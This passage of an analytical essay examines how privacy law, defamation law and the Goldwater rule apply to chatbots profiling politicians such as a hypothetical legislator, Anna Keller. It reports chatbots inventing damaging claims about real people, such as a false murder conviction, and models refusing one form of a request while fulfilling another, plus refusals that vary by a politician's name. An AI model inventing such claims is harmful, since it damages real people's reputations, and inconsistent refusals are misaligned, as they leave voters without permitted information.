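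This reasoning fits a chatbot's claim poorly, because the claim may express an opinion that nobody holds. Häuselmann and Custers doubt that a company can rely on freedom of expression for machine-generated inferences. That seems right for the company's own opinion. But users also have an interest in receiving information about politicians, so there is still an objection to letting Keller dictate the answer.

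Adding Keller's side of the story might be a better solution. Article 16 lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement, and the legal scholars Ausloos, Veale and Mahieu have proposed keeping both versions when the person and the controller disagree. Häuselmann and Custers object that the controller's duties toward such a statement are unclear and that the original inaccuracy would remain. With a chatbot, there may also be no record to attach the statement to. The company could instead insert Keller's reply into the model's instructions whenever a user mentions her. She could also publish it on her website, where a chatbot with web search might find it.

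Häuselmann and Custers propose shifting the burden of proof to the company. Once Keller contested an automated inference, the company would have to correct it or stop using it unless it could show that its own interests prevailed. This would suit motive claims much better than the current rule, since the company made the claim and should be able to explain it. It would also give politicians an easy way to challenge unflattering but well-founded assessments, so its effect would depend heavily on how regulators weighed the public's interest. The change would require new legislation.

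### Objection and erasure

Keller can already ask for a similar weighing of interests under Article 21, which lets her object to processing that a company bases on legitimate interests. She has to give reasons relating to her particular situation, such as that the chatbot is speculating about her reaction to her father's death, but she doesn't have to prove that a claim is false. The company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests.

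The right to object is probably a politician's best right against guesses about her motives. It is much weaker against a claim that she loses her temper at hearings, because voters have a good reason to know about that. She also has to decide how much to object to, because if she objects to everything and the company complies, voters may be unable to find out from the chatbot how she voted.

The right may become more important under the Council's version of the Digital Omnibus, which keeps it for AI training based on legitimate interests. In *EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans*, the privacy campaign group noyb argued that a leaked proposal from the talks put AI companies' profits ahead of fundamental rights. Member states later settled on their own text.

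A successful objection or unlawful processing can also lead to erasure under Article 17, which has an exception for freedom of expression and information. In TU and RE v Google (2022), the CJEU held that people who want a search engine to remove links to inaccurate material must show that the material, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. Keller could show this for a claim about a resignation that never happened, but could hardly show it for a description of Keller as "cold".

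If Keller disputes the accuracy of a claim, Article 18 lets her demand that the company restrict its processing of the claim while it checks. Taken literally, this would oblige a chatbot company to suppress the claim as soon as she contested it. She can also seek compensation. In Österreichische Post (2023), a postal company had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings, and a man was upset to learn which party it had linked him with. The CJEU held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Keller would therefore have to prove that the profile harmed her, though distress could be enough.

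### What regulators have done

Max Schrems tested several of these rights over his date of birth, a much simpler matter than personality. He confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he is the unnamed public figure in noyb's 2024 complaint about ChatGPT's wrong birthdays. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct the date and failed to disclose what data about him it processed, where they came from and who had received them. Noyb asked Austria's regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to answer the access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR.

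The complaint then moved from Austria to Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, records that the Austrian regulator tried conciliation in May 2024 and planned to send the complaint to Ireland if that failed. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to the access request, which noyb considered incomplete. The Austrian regulator concluded in September that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit.

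The log still listed the case as pending in December 2025. After more than two and a half years, Schrems appears to have no ruling on whether OpenAI must correct his date of birth, which can be checked against his birth certificate.

In a second case, involving a private person, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely presented a Norwegian man as a convicted murderer, mixing the invention with correct details such as his hometown and the number of his sons. When he complained to OpenAI, he received a standard reply. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him, and limit the processing of his data during the investigation.

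In the complaint, noyb also tried to prevent a transfer to Ireland. It argued that OpenAI made the relevant decisions in the United States and that OpenAI's Dublin office, with 22 employees visible on LinkedIn, mostly handled sales and customer support. The Irish regulator took the lead anyway, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen also asks whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data. Jansen's answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. Keller would therefore have a weaker claim over a short story that a user asked for than over a paragraph headed "personality assessment".

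Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) often works with companies directly instead of waiting for complaints. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and includes a separate part on the right to object. On December 4, 2026, the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and model training. Such talks could improve a product for everyone, but they don't give Keller a decision about her own profile.

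Italy's regulator has acted more forcefully. It temporarily restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and set conditions in April for lifting the restriction. One condition required OpenAI to let people, including non-users, have wrong information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the legal ground for training and a lack of transparency, and OpenAI contested the fine in court. In neither case did the regulator decide how a company should correct a claim about someone's character.

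National courts can be faster. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false claim about a campaign group's funding. That claim could be checked, and German law also separates facts from value judgments, so an injunction against a description such as "craves approval" would be much harder to get.

### Filters and removal

Suppose Keller wins and a regulator orders the company to stop its chatbot from calling her narcissistic. The company can filter the chatbot's answers or try to change the model. The table compares the main options.

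| Measure | Effect on Keller's profile | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Block her name | The chatbot stops answering questions about her | Everything in the model, and questions that identify her by her office |
| Filter certain claims | The chatbot reports her votes but does not guess at her motives | The association, which a reworded question may bring out |
| Approximate unlearning | The association becomes weaker | Possible traces, and possible damage to other answers |
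| Retrain without the material | The new model never learns from it | Old copies of the model, web pages and the model's default guesses |

A name block is the crudest measure and is close to what OpenAI offered Schrems. It would affect everyone else named Anna Keller. A claim filter suits a politician better because it leaves her public record available. Filters are cheap, and a company can adjust one in a day. But Graßhoff and colleagues point out that people have found ways around filters and that the data remain in the model. The researchers see filters as an emergency measure for cases where every other option is disproportionate.

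Retraining a model from scratch is the most thorough way to remove a person's data from it. Graßhoff and colleagues describe a legal dispute about whether one person can demand this. Some scholars think Article 17 supports such a request, since full retraining is the only method proven to guarantee removal. The CNIL considers retraining so expensive that a company may in principle refuse. A regulator seems very unlikely to order a company to retrain a leading model because of one adjective about Keller.

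Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data with less computation than retraining the model. Exact methods guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Approximate methods only suppress the data's influence, and there is no standard way to verify the result. To correct a fact, a developer can combine unlearning with training on the right answer. But removing more and more data can badly degrade the model. An attacker who compares the model's answers before and after unlearning may also be able to reconstruct the removed data.

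Claims about personality can be harder to remove than factual errors. If one article gave the wrong birthday, a developer could try to remove that article's influence. But perhaps no article ever called Keller narcissistic, and the model inferred it from hundreds of reports about her speeches and quarrels. Removing the influence of all those reports would also erase much of what the model had correctly learned about her. Graßhoff and colleagues stress that developers must test the model itself, because it can forget some of its training data and generate things the data never contained.

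Even if the company removed everything the model had learned about Keller, the model might still profile her. It might guess, as most models did with the invented names, and call her ambitious and thick-skinned because those words suit politicians. To prevent this, the company would have to train the chatbot to decline such questions or filter its answers. A filter can block guesses that erasure would not prevent, but it leaves any learned association between her name and those traits in the model.

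Another problem is that other companies may have adapted the model for their own products, and each adapted version can retain the association. Graßhoff and colleagues call these versions "models in the dark", because the people concerned, and often the original developer, don't know where they are. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to inform recipients about a correction or erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Informing every recipient will often be impossible if anyone can download the model.

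### California's rules on inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so people's rights depend heavily on their state. A California legislator in Keller's position could look to the California Consumer Privacy Act. It counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other information the Act lists to create a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends", attitudes or intelligence, among other things. A personality profile fits this wording more obviously than it fits the GDPR's general definition.

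In a March 2022 opinion, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that people can find out what a business has inferred about them. This applies even if the business generated the inference itself, and whether the underlying facts came from the person, a data broker or a public source. A business may keep its algorithm secret, but it can't withhold an inference just by calling it a trade secret. Courts usually give such opinions some weight, though they don't have to follow them.

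The act also excludes publicly available information, which originally meant government records. Amendments that took effect in 2023 extended this to information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public by the person or by widely distributed media. They also excluded lawfully obtained, truthful information of public concern. A legislator's speeches, open posts and press coverage are therefore mostly outside the act.

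It is less clear whether the act covers an inference drawn from that material. By Bonta's reasoning, the business must disclose its conclusion that the legislator needs approval, because that conclusion is not public even if the votes behind it are. A chatbot company could reply that his opinion predates the wider exclusion, and that an inference counts as personal information only if it comes from information the act protects. No court appears to have settled this. The company would have trouble arguing that a model cannot contain personal information, because since 2025 the act has stated that AI systems capable of outputting such information can contain it.

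The remedies are narrower than the definition. The right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person, so it doesn't cover conclusions drawn from newspapers. People also have a right to correct inaccurate information, but they face the same problem of proof as in Europe. If a business refuses to correct health information, the person can add a statement of up to 250 words for each disputed item. People can generally sue under the act only over certain data breaches, so the legislator could not use it to sue a chatbot company for calling her a narcissist. State authorities enforce the rest of the act.

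### Defamation and actual malice

She could try to sue for defamation instead. In the United States, she would have to show that the company communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about her to someone else, and that it was at fault. In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), the Supreme Court rejected a blanket exemption for opinions, so adding "in my opinion" does not protect a statement that implies a false fact. But a statement on a matter of public concern can create liability only if it can be proved false.

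Public figures must also prove actual malice, a term from New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) that means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The plaintiff does not have to show ill will, but must show more than carelessness, and must do so with clear and convincing evidence. The rule protects honest mistakes in arguments about powerful people, but it leaves some people with damaged reputations without a remedy.

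A language model has no knowledge or doubts in the legal sense, so a plaintiff has to look at what people at the company knew. Those people will seldom have known about an answer in one chat, but that could change once the plaintiff writes to them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, suggests that a company might have acted with actual malice if its executives and lawyers knew a statement was false and the company continued to publish it.

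Companies may also try to use Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why it does not protect AI-generated content. Their argument is strong for an invented diagnosis, which no outsider wrote, but weaker if the chatbot only quotes a blogger who called the legislator a narcissist.

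### Chatbots in court

In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. The journalist was already suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) emphasizes that the court gave three independent reasons for ruling against Walters. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors. Second, Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice he had to prove as a public figure. The court noted OpenAI's considerable efforts to reduce errors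 and rejected the argument that releasing a product known to make mistakes is in itself negligent. Third, Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him.

Walters could not get punitive damages either, because he had not first asked for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law required, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance. If general warnings were always enough, hardly anyone could sue over a chatbot's claims. But the journalist in this case knew that ChatGPT invented things and had good reason to doubt its answer. A party official who reads a plausible profile of an unfamiliar legislator has much less reason to doubt it.

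The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over a false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped the case. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its AI products had invented accusations of serious crimes against him. The Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

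Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied mainly on ordinary precedents at this stage. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, citing the chatbot's own output. The judge considered it too early to reject that theory, but the output is weak evidence because models' descriptions of their own workings are often unreliable.

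The two decisions are consistent because the Georgia court had the evidence in front of it, whereas the Delaware court only asked whether Starbuck's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Delaware's rules for this stage are also unusually permissive, as Volokh and Bambauer discuss. Starbuck alleges that the statements continued after Google's executives and lawyers knew they were false. His case could therefore test the argument about notice, though he still has to prove that allegation.

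### Could "is a narcissist" be defamatory?

In ordinary speech, "she is a narcissist" is usually an insult or an opinion about someone's behavior, and American courts would probably protect it. The protection would be stronger if a chatbot that said this about a legislator also gave accurate reasons, for example that she talks over witnesses and names projects after herself, because readers could then decide for themselves whether the label fits.

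"She has narcissistic personality disorder" is more likely to be actionable. It implies that she meets medical criteria, which a clinician could examine, and it could easily damage her career. In Goldwater v. Ginzburg (1969), a federal appeals court upheld damages against the publisher of a magazine that had described a presidential candidate as mentally ill. The jury could find actual malice because the publisher had set out to portray the candidate that way and had distorted some of the material. A chatbot company would not normally have planned anything comparable.

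Many profiles fall between these examples. "High in narcissism, 6.2 out of 7" looks like a measurement, so a reader might assume that someone had tested her. "Colleagues find her cold" implies that real colleagues said so, which could be false even if she is cold. "Driven by a need for approval" is probably safe for the company because nobody can prove or disprove it, which is also largely why the GDPR's right to correction doesn't work well against it.

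The legislator could also lose privacy by suing over a diagnosis. Because she has to prove that the claim is false, the company's lawyers could ask for her medical records and question her doctors. Her mental health might be discussed in open court even if she wins.

Keller could sue in her own country, where she may not have to prove actual malice. If she won, the SPEECH Act of 2010 would generally prevent American courts from enforcing the judgment unless it met American free speech standards. This restriction matters less if the company has offices and money in Europe.

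A letter to the company is much cheaper than a lawsuit and is useful under both systems. It starts the GDPR's one-month deadline, may preserve a claim for punitive damages in a state such as Georgia, and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know. Keller should include the exact questions and answers with their dates, the name and version of the model, and the number of times she asked, because the company may not be able to reproduce the answer.

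## Psychiatrists may not diagnose public figures from afar. Should models follow the same rule?

Even where the law allows a psychological claim about Anna Keller, a chatbot company has to decide whether its product should make it. Since 1973, the Goldwater rule of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) has forbidden members to give a professional opinion on a public figure without an examination and proper authorization. Some of the reasons for this rule apply to chatbots much better than others.

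### The magazine poll of 1964

In July 1964 the Republican Party nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president. Ralph Ginzburg, publisher of the magazine *Fact*, and his managing editor, Warren Boroson, decided to devote an issue to the senator's mind. *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969), the Second Circuit appeals court ruling that upheld Goldwater's libel award, describes how they worked. Before doing any research, Boroson wrote to a union leader that the article would be "a psychological profile" and told him what it would conclude. He then went through books and press articles, marking derogatory statements and skipping compliments in the same paragraphs. Ginzburg, who had taken two college courses in psychology, rewrote Boroson's draft to say that the senator had a serious mental illness.

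*Fact* also asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. In its covering letter, the magazine told them that psychiatrists preferred his opponent by ten to one and stated a disputed claim about his medical history as fact.

| Answer | Number | Share of replies | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fit | 1,189 | 49% | 10% |
| Fit | 657 | 27% | 5% |
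| Did not know enough about him | 571 | 24% | 5% |
| No reply | 9,939 | | 80% |

*The Goldwater Rule or Not, Our Country Needs Psychiatry*, a 2024 Psychiatric Times commentary by psychiatrist H. Steven Moffic, recalls that a majority answered no, but that is true only of those who gave a verdict. Nearly three-quarters of the replies were unsigned. Ginzburg cut favorable remarks from the letters he printed, added sentences of his own and merged letters from different people. His article also claimed that many people around Goldwater thought he needed a psychiatrist, but when questioned, Ginzburg could not name any of them.

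The jury awarded Goldwater $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, and in 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court called Goldwater's mental and physical health "proper targets for investigation" because a president controls nuclear weapons, but *Fact* lost because the jury found actual malice.

The psychiatrists drew a stricter conclusion than the court. Their main associations had written to *Fact* during the poll to reject the survey as invalid, and in 1973 the APA added the rule to its ethical principles. Under the rule, members may explain psychiatric matters in general but not offer a professional opinion on someone they have not examined. Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* notes that the 1973 text never mentions diagnosis.

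In March 2017 the ethics committee of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) said that a "professional opinion" includes any comment on a person's emotions, behavior or speech that draws on psychiatric training. Even saying that someone has no mental disorder counts, according to the association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* (2017). MDedge, a medical news site, reports that several prominent psychiatrists accused the APA of broadening the rule, although the rule's wording stayed the same. Under the 2017 interpretation, a psychiatrist who told a newspaper that Keller's interruptions suggest anxiety would break the rule even without naming an illness.

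### Four separate reasons

The American Psychiatric Association's first reason is that the psychiatrist has not examined the person. Television appearances and tweets can't replace a patient's history, medical records and a mental status examination, according to the association's *APA Calls for End to 'Armchair' Psychiatry*. The second reason is that the person has not authorized the evaluation, which would apply even to a correct diagnosis. If Keller's own doctor examined her and published the result without permission, the method would be sound, but the doctor would still have wronged her.

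The third reason is the stigma for other people with the same illness. The fourth is the profession's credibility. Paul Appelbaum, a former APA president, told Salon that "shoot-from-the-hip" diagnoses make people doubt psychiatrists' objectivity and so deter patients from seeking care.

### The case against the rule

Critics reply that psychiatrists already diagnose people they have not interviewed. In *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016), Jerome Kroll and Claire Pouncey give insurance work, expert testimony and historical psychobiography as examples, and call the rule an excessive reaction to an embarrassing episode. Kroll added in the Salon article that emergency doctors must often decide on involuntary admission with very little reliable information, and that celebrities reveal a lot about themselves while ordinary patients hold things back. The psychologist Ramani Durvasula similarly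 compared a public figure's public face with the partial story a client tells a therapist.

These comparisons weaken the claim that an interview is always necessary, but they don't fully support the critics' case. An emergency doctor has the patient in the room, has to act quickly and can revise the diagnosis later. The APA's ethics committee answered, in an opinion described by PsychiatryOnline, that expert witnesses work under a court's authority, with controls on how the information may be used.

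The most serious objection is that silence can be dangerous. Psychiatrists who invoke a "duty to warn" often cite *Tarasoff*, a California case that established a therapist's duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens. Rebecca Brendel, a consultant to the ethics committee, replied that this duty arises only when a psychiatrist has learned something from a patient that the public and the police don't know, whereas someone watching a president on television has only public information.

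That answers the legal argument better than the moral one. Bandy Lee, a forensic psychiatrist who lost her post at Yale after speaking publicly about Donald Trump, argues that the public needs to know about fitness and dangerousness, which differ from a diagnosis. On April 30, 2026, 36 doctors with expertise in mental health called for Trump's lawful removal from office on medical grounds, citing his sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Two senators' offices had the statement entered in the Congressional Record, according to *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear war.

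Doctors might be justified in relaxing the ordinary standards of examination to warn about a leader who could start a nuclear war, if they are right and voters could not see the danger for themselves. Both conditions are hard to establish from outside. The argument is much weaker for Keller, who at worst could help delay a rail bill.

Other professional bodies are less strict. In 2017, the American Psychoanalytic Association told its members that the American Psychiatric Association's rule did not bind them. For a member to make a diagnostic statement about a public figure would be "unprofessional and alarming but not an ethical violation", according to Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017). One can therefore consider diagnosis from afar bad practice without wanting to punish it.

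### Governments and scholars who profile leaders anyway

Intelligence services have long profiled foreign leaders without their consent. In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, compiled a psychological profile of Adolf Hitler to try to forecast the risks he posed. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025), which surveys studies of politicians' "dark" traits such as narcissism, traces later clinical profiling and leadership analysis back to that profile. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post profiled foreign leaders at the American government's request, and Moffic calls him the "approved exception" to the Goldwater rule. At an APA meeting, Post called the rule "a masterpiece of contradictions" (*Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants*, Psychiatric News, 2017).

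Defenders of these profiles argue that a government can't ask a hostile leader to sit for an interview, and that misjudging him could get people killed. Only a few officials read the profiles, and they can compare them with other intelligence. But "authorization" here means permission from the government that wants the profile, rather than from the person profiled. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to learn how often the profiles are right.

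Political scientists do publish personality assessments of public figures made from afar. Smith and colleagues found 40 studies since 2002 that measured dark traits in real politicians. Ratings by other people were the main method in 80% of the studies, alone or combined with other methods, and only 17.5% involved politicians directly. National leaders are very unlikely to fill in questionnaires, as Nai and colleagues also argued, so *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?* pools experts' ratings on standard scales. The study used ratings of Dutch leaders by 29 experts and of Germany's chancellor by 38, all from NEGex, a comparative survey of candidates.

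The obvious worry is political bias. The study also surveyed 200 American scholars, who placed themselves on average at 3.2 on a left-right scale where 10 is furthest right. The researchers found that ideology influenced the experts' ratings of Trump less than some critics had feared, whereas American voters were extremely polarized. They also got a consistent profile from Dutch students. This is fair evidence that the ratings reflect more than party loyalty. But it doesn't rule out a bias most raters share, and the Belgian experts described earlier agreed poorly on most traits.

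Unlike most chatbot answers, expert surveys at least report how many people responded, which questions they answered and how much they disagreed, and another team can repeat the survey with different raters.

### Do the reasons apply to a model?

The objection that nobody has examined the person applies fully to models. A chatbot could interview Keller if she agreed, but it can't examine her when a stranger types her name. Kroll's emergency-room argument doesn't answer this objection, since nobody urgently needs a diagnosis of a transport committee member. For uncommon disorders, even a model that is usually right would give most of its diagnoses to healthy people.

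The lack of authorization is also an objection to a chatbot's profile, but a weaker one, because a general consent requirement would also bar columnists from discussing public figures without permission. The APA can ask more of psychiatrists because their work depends on a relationship in which consent is essential. A chatbot has no such relationship with Keller. The profile would be harder to defend if she used the chatbot herself and the company drew on her private chats, which would resemble a doctor's breach of confidence.

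The argument from stigma is stronger for chatbots than for psychiatrists because of their scale. A psychiatrist who links lying to a disorder in an interview may reach one newspaper's readers, whereas a popular chatbot can make the same link in thousands of conversations. Scale can also hide disagreement. Although *Fact* ran its 1964 poll badly, readers could see that the psychiatrists disagreed. If a chatbot always gave the most common answer, every user would get the answer "not fit", although fewer than half of the psychiatrists who replied had chosen it.

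The argument from credibility may still apply to models, even though they have no license to lose or profession to embarrass, because people may take their answers for expert ones. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 855 answers about mental health from each of 26 models. The share of answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor ranged from 0.1% to 2.9% across nine Claude models and was at most 0.6% in the GPT-5 family, but it was 47.4% for Grok 4.3. It was 47.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.4% for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

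All the models recommended a professional much more often, in 63.5% to 97.7% of answers. That advice is sensible for a patient but useless to a voter asking about Keller, because the voter can't make Keller see one. The audit did not ask about politicians, so disclaimers might be more common in answers about them. Appelbaum's worry also roughly applies to chatbots. People who see a chatbot insult politicians in clinical language may trust it less when they need sound information about their own health.

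Moffic argues that when psychiatrists keep quiet, less informed commentators speak in their place. Chatbots can now do this too, and their training text may contain more lay diagnoses than professional ones. Moffic's argument supports letting psychiatrists say more, but it gives little reason to let chatbots diagnose.

These reasons support a rule against diagnosing, in some respects more strongly for a model than for a psychiatrist, but they don't support copying the 2017 version. An APA member who may not comment on Keller as a psychiatrist can still criticize her as a citizen, while a chatbot has no second role to switch to. If it could never use psychological knowledge to comment on behavior, it could hardly tell a voter that Keller interrupts witnesses when they contradict her.

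### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, have the strictest wording. They forbid users to profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization. They also forbid evaluating or classifying people by their social behavior or personal traits, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as one example. The policies state no exception for public figures, so read literally, they would forbid a voter to ask whether Keller is stubborn.

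OpenAI probably doesn't mean that. The wording resembles the AI Act's ban on social scoring but omits the Act's condition that the score lead to unfavorable treatment. OpenAI's explanation of an update to its model guidelines encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, but not help with violating someone's privacy. Neither OpenAI text explains where character description ends and classification begins.

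The usage policies govern users, and OpenAI's separate *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the models should behave. The October 2025 version lists damaging inaccuracies about a person among the errors models should avoid. It also instructs models to answer medical questions with information but no definitive verdict. For example, when a user reports dizziness on standing up, the model should discuss possible causes without announcing a diagnosis. That example is about the user's own health, but the case for caution is at least as strong when the person is absent. The instruction is a default that a business customer can override, although the usage policies would still apply. The first version, from May 2024, told models to withhold private or sensitive information about people but to share facts about public figures that were generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

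OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for profiles because users can put such a premise in their question, as *Fact* did in its covering letter. For example, someone might ask whether Keller is fit for office "given her breakdown", which makes the most damaging claim part of the question.

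Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is narrower. It forbids combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without the person's knowledge and consent, but only where this furthers another prohibited use. It also bans scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behavior without telling them or getting their consent. Asking a model to "rate Keller's honesty from 1 to 10" might therefore break the policy, while asking "How does Keller treat witnesses?" would not. The policy also forbids misleading information about candidates, and its section on surveillance allows for journalism.

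Anthropic also treats mental-health diagnosis as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the result before it reaches someone who might rely on it as advice, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. This requirement probably doesn't cover a curious voter, who isn't seeking treatment or deciding anything about Keller's care. The policy is harder to apply to a party official who drops her from the candidate list after reading the answer.

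Google and xAI have used more general language. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited tracking people without consent and violating others' privacy, for example by using personal data without legally required consent. xAI's policy of January 2025 prohibited violating a person's privacy or right of publicity. Neither rule settles whether Gemini or Grok should describe a legislator's character. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of these four companies and China's DeepSeek as of November 2025, and found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity.

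### What the models do when asked

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often current chatbots refuse to write psychological profiles of named politicians, so the closest evidence is on related questions.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) gave a Gemini and a GPT model 150 photographs of faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused in 92% and 91% of cases. Yet the same models often altered a photograph to make someone look "gay" or "straight". A safeguard that covers one form of a request can miss another that relies on the same stereotype. Similarly, a chatbot might decline to diagnose Keller but write an inner monologue for her that is full of symptoms.

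Refusals can also depend on the name. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how voters would rate the 2024 American presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku, which is now an old model, refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The researchers suspect deliberate election safeguards but could not confirm this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and recorded DeepSeek declining to answer about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident. The study used another model to detect refusals, and that model also counted as a refusal an answer from Gemini that only noted that there were two famous men called Michael Collins. Automatic refusal counts therefore need some care.

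Cao and Kosinski got ChatGPT-4 to rate all 226 public figures in their questionnaire study. Read literally, OpenAI's current policies might require a researcher who repeated this to get the company's permission first.

### What researchers owe the people they rate

Stanford University's ethics board approved the data collection for that research. In the United States, such boards mainly protect human subjects, whom federal rules define as living people a researcher interacts with or obtains identifiable private information about. The 600 raters clearly met this definition, but the 226 public figures they rated probably did not, because the researchers never interacted with them and asked only for opinions about them. Approval therefore meant that the study treated its raters properly, but did not settle whether it treated the public figures properly.

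The question is practical because the paper prints the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring people for each trait and links to the complete lists. Some of these people are dead, some are notorious criminals, and others are living entertainers with no public power whom the paper ranks among the least emotionally stable or conscientious. The paper labels these as perceived traits, and the names let readers judge whether the scores look plausible. But someone who searches for one of those entertainers may find only the name and rank.

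Researchers could keep most of the benefit while doing less harm. They could print examples only for people who held high office or died long ago, and give only correlations for everyone else. They could require a simple application form for the full scores, so that other researchers can check them but a casual search will not find them. They could also offer to remove living people who object, but politicians with poor scores would have the strongest reason to ask, and removing them would distort the results. A reasonable compromise might be to accept requests from entertainers and athletes but not from heads of government.

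### Four answers about Keller

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot what Anna Keller is really like and whether she is a narcissist. The simplest policy is to refuse:

> I don't assess the personality, motives or mental health of real people. Anna Keller's votes and speeches are on the parliament's website.

This policy prevents false diagnoses and is easy to apply, but the voter learns nothing, even about conduct that Keller carried out in public and in office. The voter loses more when the politician is more powerful. A prime minister who bullies officials benefits more from a chatbot's silence than Keller does, and can also afford a press office to supply a kinder description. Some users will move to a less careful chatbot. If the chatbot refuses for some leaders and answers for others, as the Oversight Board found with protest flyers, the policy also favors the leaders it protects.

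The second policy is to describe documented conduct only:

> Keller questioned 40 witnesses in committee this year and interrupted eight, six of whom had disagreed with her. In June she corrected a figure in her own speech after a witness challenged it. The linked transcripts don't establish why she interrupts people, and they are no basis for a diagnosis.

The voter can check every statement here, and Keller can answer it. The weakness is that the chatbot chooses what to include. Boroson also worked from published material, and he produced a distorted portrait by marking only the damaging parts. If the chatbot had listed the eight interruptions and left out the other 32 witnesses, it would have misled the voter even though every sentence was true. A description of conduct also takes longer to read than a verdict, and some voters want help interpreting it. For a new member with three recorded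 speeches, there may be almost nothing to report.

A third policy reports what others have concluded and where they disagree:

> A newspaper columnist has called Keller vain, citing her many photographs at station openings. A committee colleague from another party told a different newspaper that she is blunt but well prepared. Both were judging her public conduct, and neither is a clinician or claimed to have examined her.

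This policy still allows political argument and makes clear whose judgments are being reported. It is also the only one of the four that could deal sensibly with the doctors' statement of April 2026. The statement is in the Congressional Record, so refusing to mention it would protect nobody. A user who asks about it should be able to learn who signed it, what they asked for and why the APA objects to such opinions.

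A chatbot that attributes a claim to someone else still spreads it. A hostile blogger's diagnosis can do harm even if the chatbot names the blogger, and opinion can look evenly divided when one view comes from a colleague of ten years and the other from a stranger. A profile of a backbencher like Keller is better without diagnoses by people who have never examined her. The attribution must also be real. Language models easily produce phrases like "Many people around her think", the kind of claim that Ginzburg could not support in court.

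The last policy gives the model's own estimate of a trait, with its uncertainty:

> From press coverage and her posts, I estimate that Keller is slightly less agreeable than most politicians. This is very uncertain. She could be one of the least agreeable or well above average, and the estimate may reflect how people write about her. I can't tell whether she has a personality disorder.

That range may sound like excessive modesty, but it follows from the published results. Suppose the model's score puts Keller one standard deviation below average, and such scores correlate with test results at .30, which is typical for social media posts. If both follow a bell curve, the range that would include her true score 95% of the time is:

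−0.30 ± 1.96 × √(1 − 0.30²) ≈ −2.2 to +1.6

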